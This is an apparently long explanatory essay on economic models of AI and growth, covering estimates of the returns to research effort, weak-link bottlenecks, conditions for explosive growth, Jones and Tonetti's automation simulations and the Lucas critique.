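Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, differ widely. For the US economy r is about 0.3, and for computer chips it is about 5. The estimates come from fitting the idea production function to past data:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

The fit requires one series for technology, A, and another for research effort, R. Effort must also vary for reasons unrelated to how promising the research looks. If scientists crowd into a field just as discoveries become easy there, effort and progress rise together, and λ appears larger than it is. Economists usually handle this with an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing research effort. A tax break for research might qualify. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for their study of a chess engine but found none they trusted.

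### Why a steady trend gives only the ratio

Suppose research effort (R) grows at 4% a year and technology (A) at 2%. Technology's growth rate stays constant only if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β), which requires λ × 4% to equal β × 2%. So r = λ/β must be 0.5. But λ = 1 with β = 2 fits perfectly, as does λ = 0.5 with β = 1, and more years of the same trend would not distinguish between them.

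The two pairs give different forecasts as soon as research effort departs from its trend. Suppose AI multiplies effort by ten overnight, and effort then continues to grow at 4% a year.

| | λ = 1, β = 2 | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of technology before the jump | 2% | 2% |
| Growth of technology just after the jump | 20% | 6.3% |
| Technology after ten years, relative to its old path | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
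| Technology eventually, relative to its old path | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

The value of r determines how far technology eventually rises, but how fast it rises depends on λ and β separately. Estimating the effect of a sudden supply of AI researchers within a decade therefore requires both exponents.

The US record is almost as uninformative as this example because research effort and productivity have risen together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 annual observations provide only about three observations' worth of information for separating λ from β.

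### The estimate for the US economy

The value r = 0.32 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They measured research productivity, the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers, for the whole economy and for individual industries, products and firms. They found that it fell sharply while research effort rose substantially. For instance, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

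"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research output for the whole economy as growth in total factor productivity, decade by decade since the 1930s. It measures research input by dividing national investment in intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. On these measures, research productivity fell by about 5.1% a year between 1930 and 2015, halving every 13 or 14 years, while technology improved by about 1.65% a year. If λ is 1, research productivity is c · A^(−β), where A is the level of technology. β is then the ratio of the two rates, 3.1, and the returns to research effort, r, are 1/3.1, or 0.32.

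The value of 1 for λ is an assumption. If λ were 0.5, β would be roughly half as large and r would be about the same, as in the example above.

Dividing spending by wages is also a choice, and it affects r itself. Roodman repeats the calculation with consumer prices in place of wages, because research in his model uses up not only researchers' time but output in general. Wages have risen faster than prices, so dividing by prices makes effort seem to have grown faster for the same progress, and β rises to 4.0. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues try two other deflators, GDP per person and a wage series with an extra percentage point of growth a year. They add the extra point because the average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college, in which case the cost of an equally able researcher has risen faster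 than graduate wages.

| What research spending is divided by | β | r (with λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| Wages of highly educated workers | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| GDP per person | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| Wages, with one point a year added to their growth | 2.5 | 0.40 |

The right deflator depends on how the model defines research effort. A β of 4.0 belongs in a model that measures effort by spending, and a β of 3.1 in one that measures it by the number of workers. The number of workers seems the more natural measure for AI systems that take over researchers' jobs. A forecaster who uses one definition of effort with the β for the other will get the wrong answer.

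Erdil and colleagues tested how well the US data support any of these numbers. The simplest method divides the growth rate of technology by that of effort. From 1948 to 2014, technology grew 1.41% a year and effort grew 5.15%, which gives r = 0.27. This method is exact only when both grow steadily, so they added random shocks to the equation and used maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed history most probable. They estimated λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51). Their estimate of r is 0.25 (standard error 0.06), as long as λ is positive.

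That last condition matters because if λ were zero, research effort would have no effect on progress, and the US data cannot rule this out at the usual 5% level (p = 0.13). When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, the estimate of λ was negative in six. Hardly anyone believes that research has no effect on technology, but the data give little reason to think that this spending series measures the research behind US productivity growth. The case for 0.32 therefore depends on already believing that it does.

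### Chips, crops and software

Estimates for single technologies vary far more than estimates for the whole economy. The table's figures for chips and farming come from the appendix by Bloom and colleagues, which uses the two alternative deflators, and its software figures come from Erdil and colleagues.

| Technology | Measure of A | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistor density | 0.2 | 5 |
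| Semiconductor industry | Total factor productivity | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Computer vision | Computing needed for a given performance | 0.99 | 1.4 |
| Stockfish chess engine | Computing needed for a given strength | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| US agriculture | Total factor productivity | 1.5–1.6 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Corn | Yield per acre | 3.7–6.4 | 0.16–0.27 |
| Whole US economy | Total factor productivity | 3.1 | 0.32 |

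Chips have a low β even though research productivity fell faster there than in the economy as a whole. This is because β measures the fall in research productivity per percentage point of progress, and chip density has improved by about 35% a year. Sustaining that pace required many times more researchers.

These values of r are not strictly comparable, because they depend on the unit of progress. If the usefulness of a chip rises with the square root of its transistor count, then r is 5 for density but only 2.5 for usefulness, and the value for usefulness is the relevant one for an economic model. This difference in units probably explains part of the gap between 5 for chips and 0.32 for the economy.

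The decline in research productivity is widespread but not universal. Chicago Booth's *Economy-boosting ideas are increasingly hard to find* reports that corn and soybeans needed almost 24 times as many researchers to offset it. Research productivity for cotton, however, rose by more than 2% a year on one of the two measures. In pharmaceuticals, the number of new drugs approved per researcher fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

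Of the software estimates, the one for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, has the best data. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024, and converted them into efficiency by treating each gain of about 99 Elo points as a halving of the computing needed. They measured research effort by the volume of experiments, counted in test games, that volunteers' machines completed each day on the project's testing platform. This measure varied much more independently of progress than US research spending did, so they could estimate the exponents separately. They found λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, with standard errors below 0.1, and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Here the data do reject a λ of zero (p = 0.004), but they can't rule out an r of 1 or slightly more.

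For Stockfish, dividing the 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests would have given a very different answer, 2.4. This ratio is too high because it assumes that 23% growth in testing could sustain 55% growth in efficiency. If r is 0.83, it could sustain only about 19%, and progress would slow towards that rate.

The Stockfish result has two weaknesses as evidence about AI research. Contributors may run more tests when they have promising ideas, and there is no instrument to correct for that. Tests also use mainly computer time, so the result measures the effect of more experiments on software. The effect of adding researchers without adding computers may be quite different.

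For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress, and they measured effort by counting the people who had written papers. A single average rate can't determine both λ and β, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting range for r was extremely wide, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5.

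| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of practice needed) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test logical formulas) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the data behind it are poor. The two-year doubling time comes from combining the usual doubling time for hardware with a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The intervals also leave out possible errors in the equation and the author counts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

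### Why past data can't settle the software figure

More recent estimates focus on language models, where the answer matters most for AI forecasts. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort in two ways. Counting published papers on language processing gave a central estimate of r well above 1, while the other measure gave a result below 1.

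Their other measure combines staff and computing power at OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training improved threefold. OpenAI's budget suggests that computing makes up about two-thirds of research costs, so Ho and Whitfill give it two-thirds of the weight. In continuous growth rates, r is then

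1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Each measure leaves out relevant research. Language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research, so a measure based only on language papers misses some of the effort. OpenAI's figures omit academic research, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly. If all the relevant effort had grown half as fast as OpenAI's, r would be 1.9 instead of 0.96. Researchers also have only an average rate of software progress, so they have to assume that progress was steady, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

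A more serious difficulty is that researchers and computing power have grown together, whereas in a software-only explosion only the number of researchers would grow. If research effort depends on computing to the power two-thirds and on researchers to the power one-third, doubling the number of researchers alone raises effort by only 26%. The relevant r is then a third of the measured one, about 0.32, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1 after this adjustment. If computing is an outright bottleneck, extra researchers eventually add nothing, however large λ/β is. Ho and Whitfill cite work by Whitfill and Wu in which the two inputs look like substitutes under one specification, but like strong complements under another that accounts for the need to run experiments at the scale of the largest models.

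Some fitted exponents are implausible. The median λ for computer vision is 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use for AI software has the same problem. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio of the exponents is still roughly right when the exponents are not. Even if it is, the forecast for the first few years would be wrong, because it depends on λ itself. The equation also puts no limit on how much work people can do in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

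Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. One would assign computing budgets to researchers at random to measure how much their output depends on computing. Random assignment would serve as an instrument, because the size of a budget would be unrelated to how promising a project looked. Other experiments would test whether algorithms that succeed in small training runs also succeed in large ones, and measure how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better training data. If most of it comes from data, better algorithms alone would achieve less than the trend suggests, although AI could also help produce better data.

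The most informative experiments would be expensive, since testing an idea at the scale of the largest models requires a training run of that size. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI systems available within a year or two probably won't be able to do every part of AI research, so experiments with them would show diminishing returns even if experiments with a fully capable system would not. This is a good objection to experiments that use AI systems as the researchers, but a weaker one to experiments that randomly assign computing budgets to human researchers, which would at least show how badly a shortage of computing slows them down.

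### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Critics of the economy-wide estimate question both data series behind it. Estimates of total factor productivity growth can vary widely. For China between 1978 and 2004, Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.6% a year and another close to zero, mainly because the two use different figures for Chinese GDP. US data are far less controversial, but an error of half a percentage point in productivity growth would still change r by about 0.1.

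The research series is harder to construct because it is often unclear which research belongs in it. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they could not assemble a series covering all the research behind it, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. In agriculture, β is about 1.5 when they count US research and about 2.8 when they count research worldwide, though the two estimates cover slightly different years. For the whole economy, they also tried counting researchers across the OECD's member countries, and then adding China and Russia. Research productivity fell at least as much with these broader counts.

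When a field benefits from research done outside it, the estimate of r for that field will be too low if the outside research grows more slowly than the field's own, as may be the case for OpenAI, and too high if it grows faster. These spillovers also matter if AI speeds up research in many fields at once. Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, so raising effort everywhere achieves more than each sector's own r would suggest.

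Research takes time to produce results, and Bloom and colleagues allow five years for semiconductors. A lag does not change r if effort grows at a constant rate, because it only multiplies effort by a constant, which c absorbs. If the growth rate changes, the lag distorts the estimate of r. A lag would also delay the gains from a sudden increase in AI researchers.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It links US patents to census records of all private employers from 1977 to 2021 to study separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose over the period. When a firm raised its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% in the earliest years and by 0.48% in the latest.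 Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this relationship did not weaken. The growth left over after accounting for patents declined.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. If every patent adds the same amount to technology and patents per researcher stay constant, each patent is a smaller percentage improvement than the last, and β is 1. So even if ideas are not getting harder to find in Fort and colleagues' sense, exponential growth can still require ever more researchers. But patents per dollar rose, which under the same assumption puts β below 1, far below 3.1.

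Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and their estimates are correlations. Their evidence is still a good reason to doubt that ideas running out explains all of the fall in research productivity. If regulation or weaker competition held growth back, the estimate of 0.32 understates the returns to research. For example, if productivity would have grown one percentage point faster without those obstacles, dividing the growth rates would give 0.47 instead of 0.27. But Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may now gain less from one another's ideas. If so, the returns to research have fallen for the economy as a whole, even though no single firm finds it harder to invent.

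Other evidence supports the original finding. According to an OECD review, growth in broader measures of US farm technology has slowed along with growth in crop yields, and changes in climate or pests don't easily explain the slowdown. A β well above zero for the whole economy remains more likely than not, though the evidence doesn't establish that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere.

### Which forecasts depend on r

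If people continue to do the research, long-run growth is proportional to r, so the highest of the four US estimates implies 60% more growth than the lowest. A forecast of an explosion in AI software alone depends even more heavily on r, because it requires r to be above 1, and the evidence for software includes values both above and below 1. When AI can do all work, including production, r only has to make up the small gap between η and 1, and every estimate for the US economy in this section is high enough to do so.

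Forecasts that extend the 2% trend or a fitted hyperbola don't use r, and neither do forecasts of growth from copying AI workers with technology held fixed. The size of a research boom in its first few years depends mainly on λ, and the US data provide almost no usable estimate of it.

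## Why do models calibrated to data disagree about AI and growth?

Economists fitted two 2026 models to data, each with an idea production function. In one, output approaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and a small share of all other work. In the other, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075 if AI automates work at the historical pace. The models differ mainly in how much the tasks left to people hold back the rest of the economy, how fast machines take over those tasks, and how productive research on AI is.

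### How weak links limit output

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one, unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Jones illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 a rubber seal leaked in the cold and destroyed the whole craft, and better engines would not have saved it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks at a pace the modeller chooses. Tasks that are hard to automate can restrain growth however good machines are at the rest, but growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

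The size of the restraint follows from the production function. When σ is below one, each task contributes a term that shrinks as more of the task gets done, and the term falls to zero when the supply is unlimited. In competitive markets, a task's share of the total of these terms equals its share of GDP. If AI supplies unlimited amounts of tasks that make up a share s of GDP, a fraction 1 − s of the total remains, and

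new GDP / old GDP = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this formula to several shares.

| Share of GDP in unlimited supply | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so Jones concludes that infinite software would make the economy about 2% richer. That figure depends on σ being 0.5. It also leaves out discoveries that better software might lead to, which are the main reason to expect a large effect from AI.

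Estimates for all cognitive work vary more. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) cite a 50% gain given in an early version of Jones's essay, which corresponds to cognitive work making up a third of GDP and a σ of 0.5. Conversable Economist reports a 19% gain given in the published version, with cognitive labour at half of all inputs, which implies a σ of about 0.2.

The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so the people whose work AI takes over don't move to other tasks. This assumption matters little for software but a lot for cognitive work. Suppose σ is 0.3, and cognitive work, other work and capital each earn a third of GDP. If everyone freed from cognitive work were equally good at the remaining human tasks, the labour available for those tasks would double, and GDP would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold jump from automating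 90% of tasks includes the effect of this movement, and would be tenfold without it.

### How low is σ?

The most direct evidence comes from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite a review of many such studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits on σ because firms hand some tasks over to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are. Their baseline value for σ is 0.3.

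They also point to the share of US private business income that goes to information technology, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom, then fell to 3.0% even though computing power kept growing enormously. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, the economy would have shifted towards the ones computers do cheaply, and this share would have risen.

This supports a σ below one but doesn't establish how far below. Suppose computing power has grown a thousandfold relative to output since 2000 and computers still do the same tasks. A σ of 0.3 would then have cut their share of income by a factor of ten million. Their share actually fell by less than a third, which on these assumptions would imply a σ of about 0.95. More likely, computers also took on new tasks, which pushed their share back up. The evidence is therefore compatible with a wide range of values for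 σ, depending on how much new work computers took over.

### When several feedback loops combine

Davidson and colleagues separate research on AI software and on computer hardware from all other research. Growth becomes explosive in their model when

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)·β_A) > 1

The f terms are the shares of tasks AI does in producing output (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A). Each kind of research has its own β, and α is capital's exponent. When λ = 1, r for each kind of research is 1/β.

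The condition adds up the effects of a 1% rise in the supply of AI labour, which is the number of chips multiplied by the work each can do. AI labour does a share f_Y of production, so output eventually rises by f_Y%, and the extra output pays for f_Y% more chips. In software research, effort rises by f_S% and software improves by (f_S/β_S)%, which lets every chip do more. The hardware term works the same way, through better chips. General research raises technology by (f_A/β_A)%, and the division by 1 − α accounts for the ordinary capital bought with the extra output. As before, growth accelerates if these effects add up to more than 1%.

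Without the software and hardware terms, this is the earlier condition that η + r must exceed 1, adjusted for partial automation. The two new terms matter because research on computing seems to have much higher returns than research in general. The table uses a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, and sets α to 0.3.

| Where AI does the work | Contribution if AI does every task | Share that reaches the threshold alone |
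|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 0.46 | cannot reach it |

The contributions add up to about 7.5, so AI has to do only about 13% of tasks everywhere to reach the threshold. Hardware accounts for two-thirds of that total, but its r of 5 is for transistor density. If r for the usefulness of chips is only 2.5, as in the earlier example, the required share rises to about 20%.

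In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, and a singularity arrives within six years. With the values above, the left side of the condition is then 1.32. Software contributes 1 of this and hardware 0.25, so automating a small share of chip research puts the economy well past the threshold.

The result depends heavily on software's r. For language models, Ho and Whitfill's estimate falls to about 0.32 if AI multiplies researchers but not the computing power for their experiments. With that value, the left side is only 0.64, and the same amount of automation would not cause an explosion. The date of any explosion also depends on the initial rate of improvement, which the sum doesn't include. A technology improving by 50% a year reaches its singularity 25 times sooner than one improving by 2% a year with the same exponent, and the simulation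 starts from recent AI trends, which are very fast.

The condition treats each f as a fixed exponent, which is correct when σ is 1. If σ is lower, the automated tasks lose weight as AI labour becomes abundant. Suppose σ is 0.5, and AI does 20% of hardware research tasks and has a 20% weight in that research's output. If AI labour then grows tenfold while the number of human researchers stays the same, its weight falls to 2.4%. To restore its weight to 20%, AI would have to do about 44% of the tasks.

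For this reason Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, which is a much stronger requirement than a one-time rise to 13%. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise finds that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the severity of the bottlenecks.

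### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti ask how much US productivity growth since 1950 came from automation. They find that the moment of automation contributes nothing, because a firm replaces a worker with a machine just when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, since machines keep improving faster than people do. They therefore write

productivity growth = b + s_K × g

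Here b combines improvements in people's productivity with everything unrelated to automation, g is how much faster machines improve than people, and s_K is capital's share of income, which measures the importance of the tasks machines do.

Separating b from g requires an estimate of x, the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Automation concentrates people on fewer tasks. Because the tasks are complements, this raises labour productivity by x/(1 − σ) a year even if nobody gets better at any task. In the private business sector, x averaged 1.7%, which adds about 2.4 percentage points when σ is 0.3. Measured labour productivity grew by 2.3%, so b is about −0.1%. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% and capital's share averaged 35%, so g is about 3.6 percentage points a year.

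These figures are bounds and rest on the assumption that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour as the average remaining human task. Jones and Tonetti justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as difficult calculations, are often easy for machines.

They then imagine that no further tasks were automated after 1950, while machines kept improving at the same pace. Machines would have become very good at a third of all tasks and done none of the others. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements in machines would have added less and less to growth. On this calculation, 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

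No statistical agency records when tasks were automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarises online sources, to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in different years. It estimated the automated share of tasks in private business at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to test its consistency.

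The 87% depends heavily on both ChatGPT's answers and σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which implies that productivity would have fallen without automation. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, g drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and machines would have barely improved faster than people. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February talk in which Jones and Tonetti attributed about half of past growth to automation. Automation probably mattered a great deal, but the exact percentage is not yet reliable.

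### Two simulations of the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3, close to the economy-wide estimate. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They run two simulations. One continues the pattern of the private business sector, and the other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

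| | Continuing past automation | Whole economy like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial automation rate | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year | 4% of remaining tasks a year |
| Growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060 |

In the second simulation, income becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If 3% of tasks always needed a person, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year by introspection. In the first simulation, growth also explodes eventually if machines take over every task, but for about 75 years its path is indistinguishable from the path on which 3% of tasks remain human. A forecaster could not use data from those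 decades to determine whether an explosion was coming.

The numbers have changed between versions. According to Agrawal and colleagues, output in the earlier version was 4% above its previous trend after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. In the slides Jones presented in May, growth in the computer scenario reaches 13%. The blog Bayesian Investor, discussing a later draft, dates this to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2. A lower σ alone would slow growth, so other parts of the calibration must have changed too.

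The strength of the whole feedback loop comes down to a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. They give an approximation:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

The 0.5% is how fast people improve, and the 3% is initial growth in total output. This formula applies when the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Otherwise it settles at nΦ/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, set at 1% a year.

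| Initial automation rate, x | Φ if σ = 0.2 | Φ if σ = 0.3 | Φ if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the measured rate) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 1.7% (private business) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.3 |
| 4% (computers) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Without the approximation, Φ is 0.95 for private business, and growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but it rises so slowly that it is still only 2.5% in 2075. Halving the automation rate would make growth settle at 1.3%, and raising σ to 0.5 would make it explode. The data behind the slow scenario are therefore compatible with almost any long-run outcome, and the forecast is much more robust for the next few decades than for the next few centuries.

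Even with Φ at about 2, the explosion takes about 40 years. At an automation rate of 1.7%, the share of tasks left to people halves every 41 years, and at 4%, every 17 years. The automation rate rises over time, but it starts low enough that weak links restrain output for decades. Jones argues in the 2026 essay that growth can't accelerate until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

### Which assumptions separate the forecasts

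Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is lower than any of these. Agrawal and colleagues quote it as a total gain over ten years of at most 0.55% in productivity and at most 0.90% in GDP. Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy in tasks that AI can soon take over by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, a 15% saving on tasks worth 5% of GDP would raise productivity by 0.75%.

This method contains no feedback, and Acemoglu excludes AI's effect on science because large advances there seem unlikely within ten years. The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure.

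Agrawal and colleagues say that Acemoglu reached a less optimistic conclusion than Jones's earlier work because he left out research. They include science in their own model but assume that it will still need human judgement for about a decade. They would regard even a rise in growth from 2% to 4% as transformational.

In Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model, the pace of automation depends on investment. More computing power and better software let AI do more tasks, the extra output raises the return on investment, and investors respond by building more computing power. Unlike Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, GATE does not tie the speed of automation to its average since 1950.

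| Forecast | Automation | Bottlenecks | Returns to research, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | tasks that AI can take over within ten years | no feedback for them to restrain | no effect on science |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year at first | σ = 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | 4% of remaining tasks a year at first | σ = 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Davidson and colleagues | all software research and 5% elsewhere from the start | σ = 1 in the basic condition | 1 for software, 5 for hardware |

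Putting one model's assumptions into another shows which assumptions matter. If software and hardware research had the same r of 0.33 as all other research, the left side of Davidson and colleagues' condition would fall from 1.32 to 0.42, even with software research fully automated. The explosion in their model therefore depends on treating AI research as a separate activity with unusually high returns. Jones and Tonetti's model has only one stock of ideas, so AI research can't advance faster than other research.

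The models also start from different growth rates. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the stock of ideas initially grows by 1% a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has been rising by about 49% a year. A feedback loop that starts at the faster rate can reach enormous numbers within a few years. Whether GDP follows depends on how quickly AI spreads from research to the rest of the economy, and assuming a σ of 1 probably makes that look easier than it is.

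### Replies to Jones and Tonetti

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer a weak link. The post forecasts that general-purpose robots will do typical human work by about 2030, and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. Energy might still limit output, but a shortage of people would not. It adds that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to include much effect from AI that learns many different tasks.

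The point about σ is correct if automation is nearly complete, so the dispute is about how quickly automation will reach that point. According to ChatGPT's estimates, people did 19% of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about 34% of the remaining tasks every year, roughly 20 times the historical rate and more than eight times the rate in the computer industry. AI's recent progress on cognitive tasks makes a large increase in the rate plausible, but there is much less evidence for equally fast progress in physical work. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its 2005 race for them.

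Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't let researchers concentrate on bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion, even though inventions would be most valuable at the bottlenecks. The model does omit this, but firms also had an incentive to work on bottlenecks in the past, and the measured automation rate already includes their response. Concentrating on bottlenecks would speed up growth only if AI made researchers better at relieving them than before.

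Coey also criticises the lack of a separate loop in which AI improves AI, and the comparison with Davidson and colleagues suggests this is the more important omission. Coey's suggestion to add digital workers, whose number grows with investment, would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task where they are cheaper. The effect would depend on whether digital workers were cheaper at the tasks that have so far resisted automation.

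People might also use AI to do bottleneck tasks better without automating them. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so better machines can't make people more productive at the tasks they still do. If AI assistance made people's productivity in the last human tasks grow by 2% a year instead of 0.5%, long-run growth with permanent weak links would be about four times as high, though still far from explosive.

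Finally, Coey doubts that the idea production function would stay the same. AI might lower β by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and raise λ by helping them direct their efforts better. If β fell from 3 to 2 and nothing else changed, Φ in the slow scenario would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode in that scenario too.

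## Would relationships estimated from the past survive advanced AI?

Fitted trends and growth models are both estimated using data from a world in which people do most of the work, but a forecast for advanced AI applies those estimates to a world in which machines might do it. This is risky because people adjust their behaviour to new conditions, which can change the relationships estimated under the old ones. Robert Lucas made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

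### Inflation and unemployment

One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The large forecasting models of the time implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas described a small model that would produce the same data but in which this policy would fail.

Sellers in this model see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When their price rises, demand for their product may have grown, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices may be rising, which isn't. They therefore respond to only part of any unexpected rise:

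output relative to trend = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2%. Output is then 1% above trend in years when inflation is 4%, and 1% below trend when inflation is zero. An economist with decades of such data would find a stable relationship and predict that permanent inflation of 10% would keep output 4% above trend. But once people expect 10%, the term in brackets is zero and output returns to trend. The slope, k, can change too. It falls if the general price level becomes more erratic, because sellers then have more reason to ignore a rise in their own price.

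More data from the old regime would not have helped. The economist's line was accurate as long as people expected 2%, because that expectation was implicitly included in its intercept.

Lucas accepted that the big models forecast well over a few quarters. Forecasters achieved this partly by adjusting the models. If an equation had recently predicted too much, they lowered its constant by the average error. This works when relationships drift slowly, but the drift accumulates. Suppose the trend growth rate shifts at random by about 0.1 percentage points a year. That hardly affects a forecast for next year, but after a century the growth rate would typically be off by a percentage point and the level of output by a factor of about 1.8. Good forecasts for the next few quarters are therefore little evidence that a model is reliable over decades.

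### When a forecast needs a structural model

Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, recounts Jacob Marschak's 1953 argument about when a forecaster needs a structural model, or model of causes. If a government has tried a policy before, the forecaster can look up what happened, with some allowance for other circumstances. The forecaster needs a structural model when the change lies outside past experience.

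Marschak's example was a new tax on a product. Suppose buyers want 100 − 2P units at a price of P, and sellers supply 3P. Without a tax, the price is 20 and sales are 60 units. With a 50% tax, buyers pay 1.5P when sellers receive P, so buyers want 100 − 3P units and the market balances when this equals 3P. Sellers then receive 16.7, buyers pay 25 and sales fall to 50. A forecaster could predict these changes from the two equations if earlier price changes had revealed how buyers and sellers respond, but could not predict them from a trend in past sales.

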